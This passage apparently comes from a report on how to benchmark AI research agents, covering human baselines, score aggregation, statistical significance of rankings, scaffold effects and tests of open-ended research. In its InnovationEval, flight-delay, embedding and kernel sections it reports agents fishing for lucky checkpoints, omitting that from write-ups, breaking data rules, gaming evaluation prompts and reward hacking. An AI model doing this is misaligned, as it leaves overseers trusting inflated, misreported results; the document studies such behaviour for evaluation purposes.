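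### Human experts on the same clock

The most direct way to compare an agent with people is to give people the same task, machine and deadline. *RE-Bench*, which the evaluation organization METR published in 2024, did this on a larger scale than earlier tests of research agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, divides its seven tasks, called environments, into three groups:

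- **Shorter running time:** speeding up a fine-tuning program, and writing a fast low-level program for a GPU.
- **Lower loss:** repairing a model with scrambled word vectors, predicting good settings for a large training run from small ones, and building a language model without some of the usual operations.
- **Higher win rate:** training GPT-2 to answer questions, and writing a scaffold that solves programming contest problems in the language Rust.

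METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Each attempt started from a working but poor solution, which scored 0, and METR's own strong solution scored 1. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%.

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, leading models in 2024. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the best agent with a total of 32 hours. Agents could write and test code within minutes. The experts needed time to understand the problem, but gained more from each additional hour.

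The 32-hour result combines separate attempts. For people, it is the best of several eight-hour sessions, not the work of one person over four days. One person working that long might have done better by building on earlier work, or worse by staying with a bad idea.

Most of the expense is labor. The 71 attempts took 568 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at the $150 per hour that METR assumes in a later study. That is about $12,000 per task for roughly ten attempts, excluding GPUs and recruitment. By comparison, Garikaparthi and colleagues list the cost of an agent run at about $123. But organizers pay for the human results only once and can compare every later agent with them, as long as the tasks and hardware stay the same.

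Agents have since become much better at these tasks. METR later converted each score to a pass or a fail, using thresholds based on human results. In a Stanford collection of those *RE-Bench* results, Claude Opus 4.5 has an average success rate of 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 has 97%. Humans therefore no longer hold their narrow lead at eight hours. A pass rate near 100% also leaves no room to rank newer agents, and it does not show how far above the threshold they scored or how they would compare with the best of several experts.

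Organizers who want to repeat the exercise need rules for people as exact as those for agents. The clock should start when a person first opens the instructions, and the evaluator should score the person's model exactly as it scores an agent's. If organizers save scores throughout each session, they can plot a human curve beside the agents' curves. The rules must also state whether people may use AI tools, because someone working with a coding agent is not a purely human baseline. Organizers should report how experienced the participants were, since an agent might beat graduate students but lose to specialists.

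### A public record with a known history

Open contests are a cheaper source of human results. In the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a model as fast as possible to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They may change the architecture, the optimizer and almost everything else. By April 2026 the contest had 82 records, and the training time had fallen below two minutes. Each record comes with its code, so an agent can start from the record that stood on a given date.

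A comparison with a record is only fair if both programs run on the same machine. METR describes how the speedrun handles this. One contributor reran a record of 86.10 seconds and measured 86.74, then measured 86.22 for the improved program. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second improvement from the old record and set the new one at 85.58. Without the rerun, the improved program would have seemed slower than the old record.

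The starting date also matters because models may already know about later improvements. In an early experiment, METR started agents from a November 2024 record. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. METR discarded these runs as evidence and moved the start to record 78, from March 2026. When asked, none of the models could name any records after that one. A drawback of the recent start is that agents had already contributed to some of the earlier records, so the improvements easiest for an agent to find may have been gone.

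### The budget at which people overtake agents

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to define an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is the better buy, and above it, people are. If people pay $c$ for each 1% improvement and an agent achieves an improvement of $A(x)$ percent with $x$ dollars, the horizon $x^*$ satisfies

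$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}.$$

To estimate $c$, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 142 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8%, which is 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the labor behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 per hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

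Six agents then tried to improve record 78. Each had continuous access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, which showed that those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only lucky measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. The expected improvement from people at that budget is $3{,}300/2{,}500 = 1.3\%$, and the agent had achieved the same. Its progress had nearly stopped by then, while METR assumes that people continue at the same rate. If a future agent keeps improving as steadily as people do, its line and theirs may never cross, and the agent would then have no horizon.

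The result depends heavily on the price of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the order of the two agents reverses. The true price is probably above $2,500, because METR leaves out much of the thinking behind the records. One contributor reported about 500 additional hours of background work, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, which is more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews.

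METR also counts GPU costs for the agents but not for the people, though the people's GPU costs were small relative to the cost of their labor. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for 25 records between them, or roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of labor. For the agents, GPUs made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but a more efficient scaffold would not extend the horizons by much because the agents had run out of both money and improvements to make.

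Some of the agents' gains were also of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Most of the rest was fitted too closely to the exact target loss. Counting only the acceptable changes would lower the two horizons to about $2,000 and $1,150, if the agents' progress had already leveled off by then.

METR's dollar figures are therefore rough, but its method has a clear advantage over paying experts for a new test because it uses work people had already done on a problem they cared about, after the easy gains were gone. Both of the stronger agents have successors, so the reported horizons are weak evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026.

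### What "gap closed" means

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, uses a different track of the speedrun. This track fixes the data and the model being trained and counts the training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, so contestants mostly work on the optimizer. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models. Each attempt had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

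The agents started from a tuned program that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. Prime Intellect used its own test, which requires the average loss of eight training runs to be below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The program needed 3,290 steps to pass this test, so Prime Intellect used 3,290 as the baseline.

The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps. The lowest human claim was 2,600, so the agent closed

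$$\frac{3{,}290 - 2{,}726}{3{,}290 - 2{,}600} = \frac{564}{690} = 81.7\%$$

of the gap. The calculation is correct, but the two anchors have different standing. Prime Intellect measured the starting point with its own test, while the 2,600 comes from an entry that the speedrun's maintainers had not yet accepted. If that entry also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter test, as the starting program did, Fable 5 would have closed 86.8% of the gap.

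The starting point affects weak agents much more than strong ones. For the same track, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) gives an AdamW baseline of 5,625 steps and a stronger baseline of 3,325. The table shows how changing the anchors affects two agents.

| Start | Human record | Claude Fable 5 (2,726 steps) | Kimi K2.7 (3,240 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,290, as Prime Intellect measured it | 2,600 | 81.7% | 7.2% |
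| 3,250, as the leaderboard accepted it | 2,600 | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| 3,290 | 2,640, if the record needs 40 more steps | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| 5,625, with the AdamW baseline | 2,600 | 95.8% | 78.8% |

Measured from the AdamW baseline, Kimi K2.7 would seem to have closed more than three quarters of the gap, although it barely improved on the tuned program. Prime Intellect started from the tuned program, which made the difference between the agents visible.

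The comparison between agents is less well matched. Prime Intellect started at least three attempts for most models, picked the best after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. At that point, Fable 5 had closed 40.6% of the gap and Claude Opus 5 had closed 35.5%. Fable 5's best attempt ran for 8.7 days, while Claude Opus 5's ran for 2.9 days and came second with 53.6%. Fable 5's lead grew from 5 points to 28, partly because it ran three times as long. Prime Intellect also compares the agents at equal times, which is a fairer way to rank them.

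The people who set the record had no time limit. They could read papers and build on each other's entries, while each agent worked alone from one program. The percentage measures how close an agent came to the best known result, not how it would compare with a person given the same eight GPUs and one week.

A benchmark that scales scores against a human or published result should state who or what produced that result. Vals AI's *RSI Index* sets 0 at the starting baseline, 1 at the theoretical best, and 0.5 at a reference that may be a published result, a human's or a leading AI model's. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that an agent matched a person on one task and another AI model on the next.

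## Turning runs into scores and rankings

After running a benchmark, the organizers have several runs per task and scores in several units. To rank the agents, they have to put the tasks on one scale, combine the repeated runs, and check which gaps are too large to be chance, and any of these steps can change the order.

### How the Munich aggregate adds up

Kampa and colleagues divide each agent's improvement on a task by the starting baseline's score, then average over the seven tasks:

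$$\mathrm{Agg} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{t=1}^{7}\frac{s_t - b_t}{b_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's average score on task $t$ and $b_t$ is the baseline's. Where lower scores are better, the numerator is $b_t - s_t$. For Claude Opus 4.7, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Improvement | Share of the total | Improvement from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | 39% | 19% | 100%, but unreachable |
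| Image classification | 101% | 48% | 192% |
| Segmentation | 22% | 11% | 52% |
| Graph learning | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| Tabular prediction | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Time series forecasting | 2% | 1% | 100%, but unreachable |
| Text classification | 16% | 8% | 26% |

The average is 30.2%, and image classification accounts for 48% of it because that task's starting program is so weak. Its accuracy starts at 34.3% and can improve by at most 192%, while the tabular program starts at 80.6% and can improve by only 24%. On this scale, an agent that classified every row of the table correctly would gain less than one that raised image accuracy from 34.3% to 43%.

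Leaving out one task at a time shows how much the ranking depends on each. Removing either image classification or segmentation (the only task that allows pretrained weights) moves GPT 5.5 above Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing any of the other five tasks leaves the top four in their published order. Opus 4.7 stays first whichever task is removed, but it loses its lead if failed runs receive the baseline's score.

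### What other scales reward

The published averages can also be converted to other scales. The table shows the top five agents.

| Agent | Relative improvement | Share of errors removed | Share of the gap to the published reference | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 44.0% | 96% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 43.1% | 83% | 3.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 43.3% | 89% | 2.0 |
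| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 42.3% | 68% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | 36.0% | 69% | 4.7 |

Scoring agents by the share of errors they remove gives more weight to gains near the ceiling. In tabular prediction, GPT 5.5 scores 97.2% and Sonnet 4.6 scores 96.3%, a gap of less than one point but about a quarter fewer errors. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) avoids this scale when it reports relative improvements, because small changes look large on datasets that are almost solved. Whether those changes deserve the extra weight depends on the task, since the last few errors are often the hardest to remove but may also be mislabeled examples.

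Scoring an agent by the share of the gap it closes between a starting baseline and a reference rewards it for approaching a known good result, but this works poorly when the gap is tiny. In forecasting, the baseline has an error of 0.384 and the published reference 0.375, so a difference of 0.009 counts as much as the full gap between a poor image classifier and a good one. Opus 4.7 closes 88% of the forecasting gap, while Opus 4.6 scores −61%. That one task accounts for 90% of the difference between the two agents on this scale and drops Opus 4.6 below Kimi K2.6.

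*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune hyperparameters, limits the effect of extreme scores by clipping each task's score to between −1 and 1. Clipping would not help here, since −0.61 is within those limits. It would also lower Opus 4.6's average to 64%, because the agent would lose credit for beating the references in image and text classification. It would be better to use this scale only for tasks where the gap is several times the variation between runs. In forecasting, the standard deviation of Kimi K2.6's five scores is 0.0115, more than the entire gap.

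*PostTrainBench* describes its weights, the inverse of the gap between the official and the untouched models, as favoring harder tests. Some algebra shows what they do. If $c_i$ is the share of the gap that an agent closes on test $i$, its overall score is

$$\text{score} = 7.5 + 43.6 \times \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i$$

where 7.5 is the base models' overall score and 43.6 is the distance from there to the official models' 51.1. The overall score is thus the average share of the gap, converted to a different range. In these terms every test counts equally, and the 23.2% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored means that it closed 36% of the gap on average.

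Function calling has the smallest weight, yet it accounted for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain because the agent closed 89% of the gap there. Another quarter came from graduate-level science, where the agent's models averaged 25.5%, about what guessing would give. The base models scored only 8.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required format. A model that learns only to guess in the right format therefore closes 60% of the gap on this test and adds 3.7 points to the overall score. For multiple-choice tests, the score from guessing would be a better zero point than the base model's score.

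*FML-bench* divides each improvement by the metric's theoretical range, so a gain of ten accuracy points counts the same on every task. It also counts losses as zero, which favors risky changes, because an agent that gained ten points in one run and lost ten in the next would average five. In their benchmark, Lyu and colleagues give the worst human baseline 0 and the best 0.5, then take the geometric mean over the settings in which they test a method. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so this scale rewards methods that work in every setting.

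Ranks ignore the size of a difference. In text classification, the three Claude models are nearly tied but still take second, third and fourth place. Ranks also depend on which other agents took part. Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 tie with an average rank of 2.0, but Kimi K2.6 finished between them in graph learning. Without Kimi, Opus 4.7 would have won with an average rank of 1.86, with no change in either agent's results.

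This problem is well known in voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies his theorem to benchmarks. The most demanding condition is that the order of two candidates should depend only on how each voter, or here each task, compares those two.

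Some numerical scales have the same weakness. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tabular prediction contests, gives the best model in each contest 1 and the worst 0. On this scale, GPT 5.5 would get 0.80 on the Munich segmentation task with all seven entrants, but 0 if only the top four had entered. Such scores cannot be compared across tables, and each new entrant can change the existing scores.

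Fixed anchors that the organizers measured themselves avoid this. A tuned baseline and a strong solution under the same budget are good choices. Ranks are still useful as a check, since no single task can dominate them. *FML-bench* reports both each agent's average improvement and the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. The two leaders are as close on one measure (58.5% and 57.4%) as on the other.

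### Average run or best run

Kampa and colleagues rank agents by the average of their runs and report each agent's best of five runs in an appendix. By best run, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 tie at 32.5%, and Opus 4.7's lead over last-placed Qwen shrinks from 11.4 points to 5.2. Scoring by best run helps erratic agents most, because their best runs are furthest above their averages.

The best run is still the right measure when someone will use the result and discard the other attempts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports the best run because its aim is discovery, and a new insight is valuable even if other runs missed it. When runs were repeated, gains from ordinary engineering recurred in almost every run, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. Organizers who score agents by their best run should at least give every agent the same number of attempts and report that number.

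*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much extra attempts improve an agent's score. The agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers ran six combinations of model and scaffold 52 times each and scored each final program by AUROC on a million flights the agents never saw. Keeping the best of several attempts, chosen on separate evaluation data, mainly protected against a bad run. It raised the typical AUROC from 0.741 to 0.749 with three attempts and to 0.755 with ten.

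Selecting by score alone, however, would have picked a run that broke the data rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke them. Five trained on the labeled evaluation file, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were predicting. These ten included the seven highest scores, and removing them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Organizers therefore have to check for breaches before they pick a winner.

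For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, two measures show how much depends on luck: pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that DeepSWE-preview, an open model, solved 34.4% of software repair tasks in a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Pass@k is more relevant to a company that can test each result, and pass^k to one that cannot.

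A benchmark also needs a rule for failed runs. *TML-Bench* takes the median of the first five successful runs. One extreme result hardly affects the median, but counting only successes hides unreliability. An agent that needs 15 attempts to get five valid results can score the same as one that succeeds every time. Garikaparthi and colleagues keep this information visible by separately reporting how much of each task an agent completes.

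### Why the best of many attempts overstates progress

Selection also distorts the scores within a single run when an agent keeps every change that raises its measured score, as in Karpathy's loop. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The agent will keep this change about 16% of the time. When it does, the logged gain will average half a point, although the model got one point worse.

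Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it with language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. When the loop chose between versions on 16 examples, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256 examples, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The models and test sets were small, so the same cause will produce a much smaller excess on a task with 10,000 images.

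Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably improve the final results in these experiments. The simple loop's choices were as good as any, and only its reported gains were wrong. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused examples removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. A large hidden test set solves both problems if the organizers also score the starting baseline on it.

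### Deciding whether a gap is real

Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 percentage points in the Munich aggregate. The published standard deviations are enough to test this lead. If an agent's scores on task $t$ have a standard deviation of $d_t$ over $n_t$ successful runs, the standard error of its aggregate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{7}\frac{d_t^2}{n_t b_t^2}}.$$

This comes to 0.52 points for Opus 4.7 and 0.71 for Sonnet 4.6. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.71^2} \approx 0.88$ points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from −0.8 to 2.6 points, and would be slightly wider with a correction for the small number of runs. The interval includes zero, so the results do not show which agent is better.

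The same calculation does not resolve the order of any two of the top four agents, but it does place all four above the other three. Fourth-placed Opus 4.6 leads fifth-placed Kimi K2.6 by 4.8 points (interval 1.4 to 8.1). Differences on single tasks can also be clear. In text classification, GPT 5.5 beats Sonnet 4.6 by 1.1 points (interval 0.8 to 1.4).

Image classification contributes most of the aggregate score and most of its noise. It accounts for 94% of the variance in Opus 4.6's aggregate score, so a scale that gave this task less weight would also make the ranking more precise.

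These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same seven tasks. A different set of tasks could favor other agents. Opus 4.7 had a better average than Sonnet 4.6 on six of the seven tasks, but two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that Opus 4.7 would do better on new tasks.

To plan the number of repeats, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

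$$n \approx \frac{16\,d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the true gap, and $n$ is the number of runs per agent that gives an 80% chance of detecting it. For the lead of Opus 4.7 over Sonnet 4.6, this gives about 30 complete passes through the Munich benchmark instead of five. That would take up to 210 A100-hours per agent, which is affordable for many groups, though a gap of 0.9 points may not be worth the expense.

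In the flight-delay experiments, the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six averages. When two scaffolds using the same model were compared with three runs of each, the weaker scaffold beat the stronger one in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the largest gap between two scaffolds with the same model would take about 66 runs of each. Many published comparisons use three runs or fewer.

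A benchmark with many tasks can rank agents with fewer repeats, because luck on one task partly cancels luck on another. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, the same agent's result on the same task typically varied by 7 to 13 points. But the ranking of eight agents hardly changed over three rounds, and only agents ranked close together changed order. The gaps between agents were also large, with averages from 11.8% to 35.8%. Small gaps take many runs to detect, even with 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that their software benchmark needs about nine runs to detect a difference of two points, and 36 to detect one point.

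### When a rank supports a claim of superiority

Two papers from September 2026 examine what readers can conclude when one agent ranks above another. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined the top ten entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Some repositories supply many more tasks than others, so Huang recalculated the scores with equal weight for each repository. Huang counted a lead as supported if its confidence interval excluded zero, the gap was at least two points, and reweighting did not change the conclusion.

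Ten entries form 45 pairs. Only five of the leads passed, 39 were too small or too uncertain, and one depended on the weights. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for 45 comparisons at once, none of the leads passed. Two of the leading entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks out of 500.

More data might separate the agents in an unresolved pair, so the pair is not necessarily tied. Huang also looked only at the top of a crowded leaderboard, where close scores are most likely. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in rank, but it has little bearing on agents far apart in the table.

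More data would not help if the agents worked under different conditions. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* with two programs that write reports from a collection of papers. Program A writes better reports than program B from the same papers. But A's search tool finds 20% of the relevant papers and B's finds 40%, so B gets the higher score. Testing both on more topics would only make the wrong conclusion, that B is better at writing reports, look more certain.

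Han and colleagues therefore check the conditions before anyone looks at the scores. They applied this check to all 21 pairs of seven published systems that write reviews of biomedical research. A careful conventional analysis found a significant difference in 14 pairs. The check rejected 11 pairs, including seven of those 14. Six of the rejected pairs involved a system that ran on a different language model from the rest. The other five involved the system that came first in the conventional ranking. It had been given the bibliography of the review it was supposed to write, while the systems it was compared with had to search for papers.

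Whether a pair passes depends on the claim. Someone choosing a complete product doesn't need the language models to match, because the model is part of the product, and Han and colleagues allow such comparisons in their main leaderboard. The system with the bibliography had an unfair advantage under either claim. Designers of research benchmarks can use the same check by listing the conditions that must match and removing any pair that fails before calculating a ranking.

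For the remaining agents, Han and colleagues report a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank. Based on the confidence intervals above, each of the top four Munich agents could be anywhere from first to fourth, and each of the other three from fifth to seventh. Correcting for 21 simultaneous comparisons would probably make the boundary between fourth and fifth place uncertain too.

### Results belong to a model and its scaffold

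Only six of the 21 pairs of Munich agents share a scaffold, so the other 15 compare combinations of model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold can affect scores more than changing the model. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode, where it ran only once per test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Claude Code (17.1%) and OpenCode (17.3%). Opus 4.5 was therefore far ahead when both models used OpenCode, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was ahead when each used its own developer's scaffold.

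Switching to a better model can also raise scores more in one scaffold than in another. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, the average AUROC rose by 0.015 in a scaffold called pi but by only 0.006 in OpenCode. On flights from a later year, the difference between scaffolds was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear.

Rankings tend to change less than scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that predicted rankings stayed close to the real ones across eight benchmarks, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, but predictions of exact scores got much worse when the scaffold changed. Even with a correlation of 0.9 across a whole table, the predicted order of closely ranked agents can be wrong, and claims that one agent is better than another usually concern agents that are ranked close together.

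Each row of a leaderboard should name the scaffold and its version next to the model. To support a claim about models alone, organizers need to run several models in each of several scaffolds, which multiplies the number of runs. They can reduce that number by running every model in one common scaffold and repeating only the closest comparisons in a second.

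## What a restricted score says about research ability

An agent that trains a good small model in two hours has shown that it can train small models. To do AI research, it would also have to improve systems that are already good, invent methods, work without a ready-made score, and find improvements that hold outside the test, though readers often infer research ability from the small-model result. Several studies from 2026 tested these abilities more directly.

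### Weak and strong starting points

El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026), in *AUTOEMBED*, found that an agent's success depends heavily on the model it starts with. Agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve a text embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. All four agents improved a raw text encoder, raising its score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8. The best came within 1.5 points of a published embedding model of the same size, although it was 14 points behind on document retrieval. None of the agents meaningfully improved a model that was already strong at embedding.

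With the same time limit and GPU, agents gained more than 20 points in one setting and almost none in the other. Most Munich tasks start from a weak program, so they resemble the first setting, while a company trying to improve its best model is in the second. The strong model also had less room for improvement, and ten hours may be too little for anyone to improve it. A matched human baseline would help to separate the agents' limits from the task's.

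A high score doesn't prove that the agent trained anything. One submitted encoder was byte-for-byte identical to the base model, and two thirds of its gain came from prompts, short texts added to the input. Six submissions used prompts tied to the names of the evaluation tasks. These prompts may not help a user whose task has a different name.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method as good as one that people invented. The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for the two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to have learned about it. Each had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining, and beat a strong existing baseline.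 They had no internet access but could each use 3,000 GPU-hours, about 85 times what an agent can use in five attempts at all seven Munich tasks.

Only Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by reusing older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although it closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. One likely reason is that a speedrun rewards many small changes, which an agent can test one at a time.

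Both agents also inflated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also overstated how new their methods were. Organizers with a hidden test set can correct an inflated score fairly easily, but a company that used these agents for research would need people to check every result.

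Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it as the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

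The 15% figure needs some caution because SDPO is a single method, and Epoch AI chose it from research that had succeeded. The comparison leaves out people who spent similar effort on ideas that failed, so nobody knows how often a human team would do better than 15% with 3,000 GPU-hours. A small test can also miss rare successes. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw an agent beat a paper's published result in one run out of 15, and an agent with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about half the time. InnovationEval is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not reliably invent methods of this quality, but weak evidence about how often they might succeed.

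### Research without a score to improve

InnovationEval still gave agents a metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them only a research question. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent researched each question and wrote a paper, which the original authors reviewed like any other submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

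Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. The first was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality. The second was how to detect that a pretrained model for tables, such as TabPFN, has become less accurate because the data has changed. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens, separate credit for GPUs, and open web access. The authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

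The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU servers that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. Most colleagues the team had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the team recognized some of its own early approaches among them.

Problems began when the agents had to interpret their early results. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over, though both finished with more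 than half of their token budget unused.

Agents in a restricted benchmark rarely face these decisions. They can see from the validation score whether a change helped, and the organizers have already decided what counts as success. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had to judge whether an experiment was large enough to reject an idea and whether the paper was worth writing. A benchmark score contains almost no information about this kind of judgment.

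The study covers only two questions, and its reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them toward negative results. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

The scaffold may also have held the agents back. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, mentions an expert who thinks that a scaffold with tighter controls would solve part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. The new agent managed its money differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it also tested its ideas on too small a scale. The scaffold is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though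 one repeat with less careful tuning can't rule out that a better scaffold would improve it.

Kirgis and colleagues also chose the questions for the agents, which is a hard part of research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite broader analyses concluding that AI has overtaken human experts at directing research, after a year in which this ability doubled every three months. The evidence on research judgment is mixed, and results from even a few months ago may understate what current agents can do.

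### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A narrow score can also mislead when the agent's result works in the test but not in real use. For example, benchmarks often time GPU kernels in isolation. These are small programs that each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked whether kernels that were faster in isolation also helped in real training.

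Agents first optimized kernels for speed in isolation. The kernels then ran inside programs that train a small language model or one of two kinds of image network, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program. A combination failed if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. All agents used Gemini 3 Flash and differed only in their scaffold. The first scaffold was a simplified form of an existing agent. An automated process rewrote it repeatedly, and versions 47 and 85 served as the second and third scaffolds. The fourth was a production agent that people had developed over two years. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

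| Scaffold | Failed combinations, out of 38 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 21 | 55% |
| Version 47 | 15 | 39% |
| Version 85, the final one | 12 | 32% |
| Built by people | 15 | 39% |

Even with the best scaffold, almost a third of the combinations failed. The fall from 55% to 32% is probably real, but a rough 95% confidence interval for its size extends from 2 to 45 percentage points. The final version beat the human-built scaffold by only three combinations, too few to show that it is better.

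Srikanth and colleagues call every failure reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. Some failures may have a more innocent cause. If an operation takes a share $s$ of the total running time and a new kernel makes it $\sigma$ times as fast, the share of total time saved is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that makes an operation 1.235 times as fast. Because the operation takes only 3% of the running time, the kernel reduces total running time by only 0.6%. A correct kernel with a real speedup could therefore fail the transfer test if the researchers timed the whole training program instead of just the operation.

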